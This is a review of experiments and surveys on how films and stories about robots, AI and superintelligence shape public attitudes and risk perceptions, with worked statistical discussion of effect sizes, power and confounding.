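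Superintelligence is remote from everyday life, but a story might make it feel closer. In October 2026, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues) tested this with two other distant policy risks, cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites, but not with AI risk. Its program asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a scenario in which the risk has become real for them, and suggests phrases as they continue the story. A participant might write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training.

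Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured how close the risk felt to participants and what they thought about policy. The table gives the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

| Topic and comparison | How close the risk felt | Policy attitudes |
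|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people), against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10, not significant |
| Satellite security (894 people), against the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Personalised stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellite security much more. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this was because people had less settled opinions about satellite security, which had received about one-thirtieth as much news coverage. They did not vary how settled the opinions were, and they measured attitudes differently in the two experiments, so this is only a possible explanation.

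A film resembles the expert's story more than the personalised one, because everyone sees the same events happen to somebody else. By subtracting one row from another, we can estimate that the expert's story made the risks feel closer than unrelated writing did, by about 0.44 (0.80 − 0.36) and 0.52 (0.90 − 0.38). The same subtraction for attitudes gives −0.06 and 0.13. A fixed story may therefore make a danger feel much closer without much changing what people want done about it.

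In the 2025 YouGov poll, some respondents gave answers about superintelligence that are hard to reconcile. Their opinions seemed unsettled and might be easy to change, though heavy news coverage in 2026 may have settled some of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues questioned people immediately and tested only bad futures, so they could not say whether a story about a good future would work the same way.

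### What each process predicts for a viewer of Lucy

The five processes lead to different predictions about the same viewer.

| Process | What happens to the viewer | Predicted change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | She does not stop to ask why Lucy turns out well | Less worry about superintelligence |
| Identification | She wants Lucy to survive and finish her work | More moral concern for such a mind; perhaps a wish to be enhanced |
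| Parasocial contact | She feels that she knows Lucy, at least before the drug takes hold | More liking; less worry if she extends it to other such minds |
| Cultivation | She adds one more example to those she remembers | Almost none from one film; over years, a stronger expectation that such minds will exist |
| Prototype | She sees superintelligence achieved and put to good use | It seems more feasible and more desirable |

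The predictions conflict most clearly over how likely people think a catastrophe is. That depends on how likely they think it is that somebody will build a superintelligence, and that it would cause a catastrophe if built. A sympathetic film could lower viewers' estimate of the second chance by making such a mind seem trustworthy. It could also raise their estimate of the first, because viewers who have watched Lucy stop gunmen with a gesture can picture a superintelligence more easily.

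Suppose that a viewer starts with estimates of 20% and 50%:

0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

After the film she trusts such minds more, and lowers the second figure to 30%. If nothing else changed, her estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6%. But if the film also convinced her that superintelligence was twice as likely to arrive, it would rise slightly:

0.40 × 0.30 = 12%

A viewer could come to like superintelligence more and also expect catastrophe more, without contradicting herself. Another viewer might dismiss the idea as fantasy, as Hawking and colleagues feared. She might then halve her estimate of the chance that superintelligence is built, but not change her estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if built. Her overall estimate of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 5%, although she trusted the machine no more than before.

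Green and Brock found a similar combination in their more absorbed readers, who liked Katie better and thought stabbings more likely. But Katie was the victim. In *Lucy* the audience likes the dangerous character, and liking her gives viewers a reason to play down the danger that her powers make vivid.

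## Experiments with films and stories

People choose their own films, so a survey that found more trust in machines among fans of *Her* could not show that the film had persuaded them. In an experiment, researchers assign films or stories at random, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. They then compare the groups' answers. Few researchers have done this with fiction about intelligent machines, and the fiction they used featured care robots, weapons and an office assistant, but no superintelligence.

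### Students and a care robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, the experiment most like a trip to the cinema, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a whole film and questioned them twice. They expected a story about a robot to give viewers a clear idea of an unfamiliar machine. Viewers would then more easily connect the machine with their own lives and become more willing to use one.

The researchers recruited 65 students from introductory social science classes. Three did not complete the follow-up, and the researchers excluded six who had seen or heard of one of the films. Of the remaining 56 students, 29 watched *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot looks after a retired jewel thief. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about three journalists sent to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both films came out in summer 2012, last a little under an hour and a half and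 are set in the near future, and they had the same IMDb rating. The students also found them about equally absorbing, with average scores for narrative transportation of 5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale.

Afterwards the students rated 21 statements on five-point scales. Seven measured how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, such as whether they could name several chores one could do. Another seven measured how well such robots fitted their principles and self-image. The last seven measured how willing they were to use one, in their own old age or for relatives who needed care. The students rated the same statements again online about 16 days later.

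The students who had watched *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of a care robot. Their average was 1.00 point higher than the control group's, or about one standard deviation, and the gap was still 0.97 points at the follow-up. An effect this large is not surprising, because most of the film shows what a care robot does.

Willingness to use a robot hardly differed between the groups. It was 0.16 points higher among those who had seen *Robot & Frank*, and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. The first gap is about 0.17 standard deviations (SD = 0.93). If the film had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first 54% of the time (p = 0.54), and one at least as large as the second 65% of the time.

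### Total and indirect effects

Appel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology. They based this on an indirect effect, the part of an influence that passes through an intermediate step. The total effect is the film's influence by every route, and in a randomised experiment it is the difference between the two groups' averages. For willingness to use a robot, that difference was 0.16.

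To estimate an indirect effect, researchers multiply the estimates for each link in a route. In this experiment, watching *Robot & Frank* was associated with a 1.00-point increase in how clear an idea people had of the robot. Each extra point of clarity was associated with a 0.38-point increase in fit with the self, and each extra point of fit with a 0.79-point increase in willingness. The product is 0.30, which is statistically significant because its 95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.70, excludes zero. But the total also includes three other routes in the same model.

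| Route from the film to willingness | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer idea, then better fit with the self | 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 | +0.30 |
| Clearer idea only | 1.00 × 0.07 | +0.07 |
| Fit with the self only | −0.30 × 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Neither | | +0.03 |
| Total | | +0.16 |

The route in the third row is negative. Among students with an equally clear idea of care robots, those who had seen *Robot & Frank* felt that such robots suited them slightly less. Two weeks later this route contributed −0.32, which cancelled out the +0.32 from the positive route through clarity and fit. The negative link was not statistically significant at either time and may not be real, but any estimate of whether the film raised acceptance has to include the routes that may have lowered it.

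Appel and colleagues suggest that people who understand a new technology better may also find more to dislike in it, which is a plausible reason for a negative route. A viewer of *Robot & Frank*, for example, learns that a care robot can cook and keep an old man company, but also that it will help him burgle houses.

The evidence for the later links in the positive route is weaker than the evidence for the first. The researchers randomised the film, so they can conclude that it caused the clearer idea, but they did not randomise clarity or fit. Students who already liked robots may have felt surer about what robots do, in which case clarity and willingness would rise together without either causing the other. Fit and willingness also had a correlation of 0.82, so the two questionnaires were measuring nearly the same thing. Someone who agrees that care robots are in line with her principles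 has more or less said that she would use one.

Ashkinaze and colleagues faced the same problem in their experiments on science funding and satellite security, where personalised stories seemed to change policy attitudes by making a risk feel closer. They acknowledge that their figures do not establish the cause, because they did not randomise how close the risk felt. They also calculated how strongly a hidden influence would have to affect both felt closeness and policy attitudes to explain away the indirect effects. The parts of these two measurements that the model left unexplained would need a correlation of about 0.40 for science funding and roughly 0.6 for satellite security.

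### How many viewers a test needs

The gap of 0.16 does not show that *Robot & Frank* left willingness unchanged, because the experiment was too small to detect most realistic effects. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of equal size and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

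2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the aim of 80% power. The same formula gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With about 28 people in each group:

√(15.7 / 28) ≈ 0.75

The experiment had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the film raised willingness by at least 0.75 standard deviations. An effect of 0.75 would make the average viewer more willing than about 77% of the students who had not seen the film. Few films are likely to have that much influence. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 on intentions for films, television and radio. If *Robot & Frank* had an effect of that size, an experiment with 28 people in each group would have detected it only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of detecting an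 effect of 0.30, an experiment would need about 175 people in each group. For an effect of 0.20, it would need about 390.

The confidence interval for the total effect runs from about −0.37 to +0.71 standard deviations, so the film could have put some students off care robots or made them much keener. The students watched in groups of 5 to 18, and people who laugh or get bored together may give similar answers, which would make the result even less certain.

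Appel and colleagues chose their sample size partly because it is hard to recruit people for a two-hour session and a follow-up. They acknowledge that the study may have had enough power to detect the indirect effect but too little to detect the total effect. The experiment therefore does not establish whether such a film makes people more willing to use a robot.

### Reading a story before meeting a robot

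When Appel and colleagues ran their study, they knew of only one earlier experiment on science fiction and robots. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet about it, and some read nothing. The researchers were interested in the uncanny valley, the idea that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect likeness makes them seem creepy.

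The people who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing, and thought better of it, according to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction. The leaflet is a useful control because it suggests that readers were reacting to more than information. The participants also judged a robot in front of them, whereas most experimenters ask about imaginary ones.

This study was also small, with 25 people in each of the three groups if they were equal. Only a large difference can reach statistical significance in groups of that size, so a significant result will tend to overestimate the effect. The study also measured people's immediate feelings about one harmless robot. A story that makes a robot less creepy may not change whether people think machines could escape human control.

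A science-fiction setting may weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which David Rapp and his co-workers placed the same information in everyday or fantastical stories, then quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used information from both kinds of story, but less from the fantastical ones. Perhaps people find it easier to keep a strange world separate from the real one. Green and Brock found that labelling a text as fiction made little difference, but their text described a realistic event, a stabbing in a shopping centre. Readers might find it easier to disregard a story about superintelligent machines.

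Naneva (2021), in *Attitudes toward robots*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, tested whether people's attitudes to a robot depend on whether they think it is fictional. She presented identical robots to some people as real and to others as fictional. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes, both to those robots and to robots in general. In another experiment, she showed people pictures of fictional or non-fictional robots, and they again reported more positive attitudes to the non-fictional ones.

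Only explicit attitudes, the ones people report in a questionnaire, changed in the first experiment, while only implicit attitudes, the quick associations that psychologists infer from indirect tests, changed in the second. If the preference for real robots is genuine despite this inconsistency, it could be a problem for film-makers who want to make machines more popular, since an audience may like a robot less when they know it is fictional. But Naneva compared fictional robots with real ones, so her experiments do not show whether a likeable fictional robot is better for attitudes than no robot at all.

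### Killer robots and fans of science fiction

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter addressed the politics of AI more directly in a 2018 study of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with images from films. Young and Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results for Good Authority, a politics site.

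They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which of several hit films and series they had seen, including some with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on the weapons, to put science fiction on their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that renaming a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for it either.

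These null results are more informative than the one for *Robot & Frank*. With about 500 people for each question order, the experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, so a reminder of science fiction probably has little effect on the average American's view of these weapons. A reminder is much weaker than a film, though. Most of these people had presumably seen *The Terminator* or something like it years before, and a list of titles could add little to any effect it had already had.

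People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly opposed if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers randomised it, and it suggests that a reminder can activate attitudes fans already hold. But this effect appeared only among the most devoted fans. If they made up a tenth of the sample, about 50 of them would have seen each question order, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.56 standard deviations. Researchers who compare many subgroups will also find some differences by chance.

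Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction as a reason to fear handing such decisions to machines, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. They concluded that Americans oppose the weapons more because of legitimate fears about them than because of scaremongering language.

Their result for fans seems to differ from one by Ashkinaze and colleagues. Personalised stories about science funding changed the policy attitudes of people who knew little about the subject, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with an expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among people who knew more, the effect was close to zero. Both results could be right, because a person may know a lot about robot films and little about weapons policy. The results suggest that experiments on superintelligence should measure people's exposure to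 science fiction separately from their knowledge of AI.

### Machines that act and machines that feel

A film gives a machine many traits at once. Samantha in *Her* acts on her own, has feelings, is funny and sounds like Scarlett Johansson, so an experimenter who found that *Her* changed attitudes would not know which of these traits was responsible. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) used short written descriptions to vary autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel) separately. They mention Samantha as a machine that has both.

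The participants, all American adults, read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. Other participants read that Corion could not do or feel such things. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working.

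Participants answered several sets of questions about AI in general. The set on perceived harm included the statement that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations. The set on support for bans covered advanced developments, including AI-enhanced humans, and the set on moral treatment included the statement that AIs deserve respect. The first experiment (254 people) varied autonomy, the second (256) varied sentience, and the third and fourth (741 and 1,451) varied both. The table gives the effect of each trait in standard deviations. I converted the figures for the third and fourth experiments approximately from the published test statistics.

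| Trait and experiment | Perceived harm | Support for bans | Moral treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, first | 0.28 | Not significant | 0.44 |
| Autonomy, third | 0.24 | Not significant | 0.22 |
| Autonomy, fourth | 0.11 | Not significant | 0.24 |
| Sentience, second | 0.32 | 0.30 | Not significant (0.24) |
| Sentience, third | Not significant | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Sentience, fourth | Not significant | Not significant | 0.28 |

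Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though only slightly in the largest one. It also made people a little more inclined to think that AIs deserve good treatment. Readers responded this way to a machine that switches itself on and changes its own task, which is a very mild version of what people who worry about AI risk fear. A film about a machine with free will could easily have both effects.

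Sentience had less consistent effects. It increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the largest. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage may have changed between the second and third experiments, since the third came after the release of ChatGPT. They also wondered whether naming the two traits had confused people who think of them as one, so they removed the names in the fourth experiment. Sentience raised moral concern more reliably, although the increase in support for good treatment narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment.

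Neither trait consistently changed support for bans, even though people who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support them (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). The experiments can't rule out a small effect on policy views, though the fourth, with 725 people in each group, makes a large one unlikely. In that experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.11. If support for bans rose in proportion to the correlation of 0.58, it would increase by only about 0.06, which is too little to detect reliably even with groups of that size. A film that made viewers slightly more afraid of AI might therefore have no noticeable effect on the policies they support.

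Another experiment, reported in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), found that people can become more comfortable with machines without finding them less dangerous. It used videos to make a conscious robot mind seem either possible or impossible. People who came to believe in such minds expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots. They were also more interested in having a robot as a companion, and more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for a donation. Yet they thought robots threatened human safety and jobs about as much as the other group did, and saw them as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive. These results don't fit the complacency account, which predicts that perceived danger falls as liking rises.

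Psychologists have also found the opposite response to robot minds. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* builds on earlier work on an "uncanny valley of mind", in which people reacted badly to robots described in writing as having advanced mental abilities. Its experiment used video to test whether people react less badly when they see such a robot physically harmed. Besson uses much the same device in *Lucy*.

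### Kind machines against hostile ones

No experiment described here varied whether a machine wished people well, which is the clearest difference between Samantha and Skynet. Corion was neither kind nor cruel. The most direct test would compare a kind fictional AI with a hostile one, but no such study seems to have been published. Appel and colleagues expected films about dangerous technology and human hubris to have more negative effects than *Robot & Frank*, but they did not test one. None of these researchers measured how likely people think it is that advanced AI will escape control or cause a catastrophe. The nearest measure is perceived harm to future generations in the Corion experiments, but people could agree that AI will cause such harm because they expect it to take their grandchildren's jobs.

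A comparison of *Her* with *The Terminator* would be hard to interpret, because the films differ in far more than the machine's intentions. Researchers could instead show two groups the same film with different endings. *Transcendence* would suit this well, since Caster looks dangerous for most of the film and the last scenes clear him. One group could watch the full film, and the other an edited version that stops while his intentions are still in doubt. Separate questions would then ask both groups whether they liked Caster, whether they trusted him, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and which restrictions they supported.

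Such an experiment would need about 780 people, each watching for up to two hours, to detect a difference of 0.2 reliably. Asking the same questions before the film would reduce the number needed, because each person's earlier answers account for part of the variation in the later ones. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, the number would fall by about half, to around 400 (780 × (1 − 0.7²)). However, viewers who have just answered questions about AI may guess what the study is for.

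The researchers would also need to check that their questions could detect a change in attitudes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment with written articles, did this by including a group that read about severe, large-scale risks from AI. If a film experiment found no change in viewers' attitudes, researchers could use a similar group to tell whether the story had no effect or the questionnaire had failed to detect one.

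## Surveys and interviews with audiences

Most adults have been watching robots and talking computers on screen since childhood. An experiment that shows people one film and questions them over the next few weeks cannot measure the effect of all that viewing, so researchers have to ask people what they have seen and what they think of machines now. None of the surveys in this section asked specifically about sympathetic superintelligences, and most measured attitudes to robots or to AI in general.

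### Particular films and remembered robots

People who have seen more robot films tend to like robots better. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 films they had seen. They recruited 155 online and 132 at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where Riek was exhibiting a robot that copied people's facial expressions. Everyone also answered 11 questions about how negatively they felt towards robots, including robots with emotions and robots' influence on society.

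People who had seen more of the listed films had less negative attitudes to robots, with a correlation of −0.28, or about 8% of the variation. The list included films with hostile machines, such as *The Terminator* and *2001*. Riek and colleagues also tested each film separately and found a significant relation for only three, all with sympathetic robots: *Bicentennial Man*, in which a household robot wants to become human, *Moon*, in which a computer looks after a solitary miner, and *WALL-E*. People who had seen one of these felt slightly less negative about robots, but the correlations were 0.12 or 0.13 in magnitude, so each film accounts for less than 2% of the variation. No film with a hostile machine had a significant relation to attitudes in either direction, so the survey does not support the idea that *The Terminator* turned its audience against robots.

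Even the results for the three sympathetic films may be due to chance. Testing 12 films at once requires a stricter threshold than usual, which Riek and colleagues state they applied. But their published statistics correspond to uncorrected p-values of about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, whereas the usual correction would require a value below 0.004 (0.05 / 12). The evidence for a link with the total number of films seen is much stronger.

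*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found a similar pattern in a survey of 379 older adults, whose average age was 66. The survey covered the robots they remembered from the media, their anxiety about robots and their willingness to use one. The more robots people recalled, the less anxious they were. People also had more positive attitudes if they recalled robots that looked human or that they had felt sorry for.

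According to Penn State, where Waddell worked, he was surprised that people who recalled more robots were more positive, whatever those robots were like. The robots people recalled most often included both the Terminator and WALL-E. Familiarity with fictional robots may therefore matter as much as sympathy for them. But how many film robots people recall also depends on how good their memory is and how much they care about films, and either of these could go with a relaxed attitude to new gadgets.

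*Optimus Primed* (Jaime Banks, 2020) is a survey of 410 US adults that separated people's feelings about robots from their ideas of what robots are. Participants first explained in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named up to nine robot characters from memory, watched a video of a real robot and gave their impressions of it. The characters they remembered, and their opinions of those characters, were largely unrelated to how they had explained robots. But sympathy for the characters seemed to matter when people judged the real robot. Banks suggests that such sympathy builds up over many characters and becomes a mental shortcut. The order of the questions may have encouraged participants to use this shortcut, because they had named their characters shortly before they saw the robot.

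If this is right, a viewer of *Her* could feel warmer towards a real chatbot without changing her ideas about how it works or what it might do. That would be a mild version of the complacency some people fear, but *Optimus Primed* included no questions about danger from advanced AI. The effect may also be small. In a later experiment, Stein and Banks found only small changes in how close people were willing to be to humanlike robots after seeing them in the media.

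### Interest in technology

Riek and colleagues acknowledged another explanation for their results, that people who enjoy science fiction may already have been interested in technology and so find it easier to imagine living with robots. Interest in technology would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the films people see and their opinion of robots. A related problem is reverse causation, in which the attitude comes first. For example, someone who already likes robots may go to see *WALL-E* because it is about one.

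Confounding alone can produce results like these. Suppose *Moon* has no effect on anybody. Of 100 technology enthusiasts, 70 have seen it, and 60% like robots whether or not they have seen it. Of 100 other people, 30 have seen it, and 20% like robots, again whether or not they have seen it. Overall, 48% of the people who have seen the film like robots, compared with 32% of those who haven't.

| Invented example | Saw *Moon* | Of these, like robots | Did not see *Moon* | Of these, like robots |
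|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 70 | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Others | 30 | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| Everyone | 100 | 48 | 100 | 32 |

In this example, the film changed nobody's mind, yet 48% of those who saw it like robots, compared with 32% of those who did not. The correlation is 0.16, slightly larger than Riek and colleagues found for any single film.

Reverse causation could also explain why only films with sympathetic robots were linked with attitudes. In the experiments by Appel, Gabel and colleagues, only flattering stories appealed more to people who already liked the subject. If the same is true of films about robots, a survey would show a link between seeing *WALL-E* and better attitudes, but none for *The Terminator*, even if neither film had any influence.

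Researchers can reduce confounding by statistical control, which means comparing people who are alike in other respects. In the invented example, a researcher who compared enthusiasts only with enthusiasts, and others only with others, would correctly find no effect. But she can control only for what she has measured, and she can also control for too much. If *Moon* makes some people interested in technology, and that interest makes them like robots, comparing equally interested people will miss that part of the film's influence.

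### Science-fiction viewing as a whole

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports the most careful survey of science-fiction viewing. The researchers used many controls, and they surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Respondents said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three on a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

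The analysis controlled for age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religious attendance, reliance on technology, respect for scientific authority and several media habits. Among people alike in these respects, those who watched more science fiction were not significantly more or less supportive of AI in March. Viewing also did not predict how their support changed by the autumn. For each step up a four-step viewing scale, from rarely to nearly every day, support in the autumn was only 0.02 points higher than among otherwise similar people.

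This is fairly good evidence against a large overall effect in that period. Given the margin of error, the most frequent viewers could have ended up anywhere from about 0.1 points less supportive than the least frequent viewers to about 0.2 points more supportive. But films people had seen years earlier would already have influenced their answers in March, so the second survey could show only changes since then.

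When Brewer and colleagues asked people what first came to mind about AI, 11% of the original sample mentioned science fiction. Of the 203 people who did, 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet and only a few named a kind machine, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. Yet people who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than otherwise similar people who did not.

An average close to zero can also hide differences between viewers. Among people who regularly followed technology news, Brewer and colleagues' model predicted autumn support of 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who hardly watched it. By contrast, among frequent viewers, predicted support was lower for those who often talked about technology (1.77) than for those who seldom did (2.65).

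Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing machines are more interesting to talk about than friendly ones, so people who talk about the films dwell on the danger. This is a guess, because nobody recorded the conversations. Adding all the combinations of habits to the model also raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether viewing comes before a change in attitudes. But Brewer and colleagues asked about viewing only in March, so they could not tell whether people who warmed to AI went on to watch more science fiction. If a panel study asked about viewing and attitudes every time, researchers could check whether viewing in spring predicts attitudes in autumn among people who felt the same in spring, and whether attitudes in spring predict later viewing among people who had been watching equally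 often.

Researchers could learn still more by questioning the panel just before and just after the release of a film like *Her*. They could then compare people who saw the film with people who had held similar views beforehand but stayed at home. Some confounding would remain. Starting a job with AI tools that month might lead a woman both to see the film and to change her opinion, and the researchers would have to ask about the job to find out.

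### Why the results differ

People who watch a lot of science fiction seem more favourable to copying human minds into computers, which could lead to enhanced intelligence. Evelyn does this with Caster's mind in *Transcendence*. In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 US adults about the technology. Support for developing it, measured from 0 to 4, was 0.27 points higher for each step up a four-level scale of science-fiction viewing. The comparison controlled for demographic background, politics, religion, total viewing, attention to science news and absorption in science fiction. The most frequent viewers therefore scored about 0.8 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, above the least frequent viewers.

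Frequent viewers apparently found mind uploading more desirable, but they were not significantly more likely to think that anybody would develop it. This was a single survey, and people who already like the idea of mind uploading may look for stories about it.

Young and Carpenter, by contrast, found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The results look less contradictory given that each group of researchers measured something different.

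| Survey | Measure of exposure | Attitude measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | How many of 12 robot films people had seen | Negative feelings about robots | More viewing, more favourable |
| Sundar and colleagues | How many media robots people recalled | Anxiety about robots | More recalled, less anxious |
| Young and Carpenter | How many hit films and series people had seen | Support for autonomous weapons | More viewing, more opposed |
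| Brewer and colleagues | How often people watched science fiction | Support for developing, funding and not banning AI | No clear overall relation |
| 2024 survey of US adults | How often people watched science fiction | Support for mind uploading | More viewing, more favourable |

Respondents were judging very different technologies. Someone who grew up with R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*, could welcome a robot into her kitchen and still object to a weapon that chooses whom to kill. Many stories would encourage both opinions. Mind uploading, unlike a weapon, also appeals to people's hopes for themselves, since a viewer can imagine surviving death as Will Caster does in *Transcendence*.

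The studies also measure exposure differently. Asking how often people watch science fiction does not distinguish fans of *Star Trek* from fans of *The Terminator*, even though their favourite stories might affect their attitudes in opposite ways. A list of titles can separate friendly machines from hostile ones, but it does not record how often people saw each film or whether they enjoyed it. Riek and colleagues also did not adjust for age, sex or interest in technology, so some of the association they found might disappear with controls like those of Brewer and colleagues. Their sample was also unusual, because nearly half the participants were attending a *Blade Runner* event.

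Support for a ban on AI is the attitude in the table that comes closest to a view about AI risk. But people may want a ban because of lost jobs or surveillance, and Brewer and colleagues combined the question about a ban with two others. None of the five surveys measured how likely people thought advanced AI was to escape human control.

### Viewers who find films realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Asked to tick what AI could do, 228 respondents (19%) chose "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to choose it than those who relied on other sources.

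People's views on the films' realism were more closely related to their other beliefs. The percentages below, which come from Nader and colleagues' published counts, compare the 455 people who thought entertainment media represent AI realistically with the 175 who disagreed. The first and last rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer to the question in that row.

| Belief | Among those who find AI on screen realistic | Among those who do not |
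|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues describe people in the first column as nearly four times more likely to see themselves having an affectionate relationship with an AI. That figure is the ratio between odds of 153 to 208 in one group and 23 to 126 in the other. The percentages are 42 and 15, so the first group's is a little under three times the second's.

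The gap in belief about a takeover is small, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 19% of the time. Nader and colleagues report a much lower p-value of 0.005, perhaps because their test included people who were undecided about realism. The larger differences suggest that people who trust screen portrayals are more hopeful about AI, more open to it as a companion and less likely to think of jobs and surveillance. If films mainly frightened the people who took them seriously, we would expect those people to be more pessimistic than others.

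Reverse causation may explain this, since people who can already imagine falling in love with an AI are likely to find *Her* realistic. Nader and colleagues did not control for other differences in these comparisons, even though they found that men and younger people were more optimistic about AI and more open to an emotional relationship with one.

They also asked about individual films. Of those who rated *Her*, 54% found its portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films, but only 29% called the portrayal in *Her* positive, while 45% called it mixed. Viewers may find Samantha charming, but many probably also considered that she leaves a lonely man behind.

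Before the survey, Nader and colleagues held discussion groups at the University of Texas at Austin and showed participants clips from several films. After *Terminator 2*, only one participant thought that an AI catastrophe was realistic, but expected it to be nothing like the film. This participant imagined a superintelligence that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another, and that destroyed the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. That is close to the danger that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence describe. The film about a malicious machine prompted the participant to explain why a catastrophe wouldn't require malice, though the idea presumably came from somewhere else.

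### Vivid disasters and vague good futures

Attractive descriptions of AI do not necessarily reassure people. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), a British survey about four hopes and four fears for AI, found that only the hopes that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life produced more excitement than concern. The hopes for pleasure and company and for power over others did not. The survey measured reactions to AI in general, and its results are dated because respondents answered years before most people had used a chatbot.

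Questionnaires of this kind ask people to react to ready-made futures. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) instead asked 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, to imagine their own. They interviewed 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, after its release. None of the students studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

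The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without considering how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. This allowed Vicsek and Pinter to distinguish what students imagined from what they expected, since a person can picture a robot uprising in detail without believing in it.

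The students described bad futures easily. One imagined everything in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and survivors living in small groups under a machine dictatorship. He thought this scene probably came from a film but could not remember which. Others described people who were no longer needed, or who preferred machines to one another. Many mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror* without prompting.

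Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and abstract. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. When students gave details, they usually described present-day conveniences with small improvements, such as robots that cook and wash up or a house that obeys spoken commands. Few mentioned a film, and Vicsek and Pinter found only a handful of references to positive portrayals, from *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*.

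They call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They think science fiction has given people plots, characters and turning points for disasters but very little comparable material for good futures. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe. One who found the good future easier explained that he wanted it to happen, which suggests that some students may have been reporting their hopes rather than how hard the task was.

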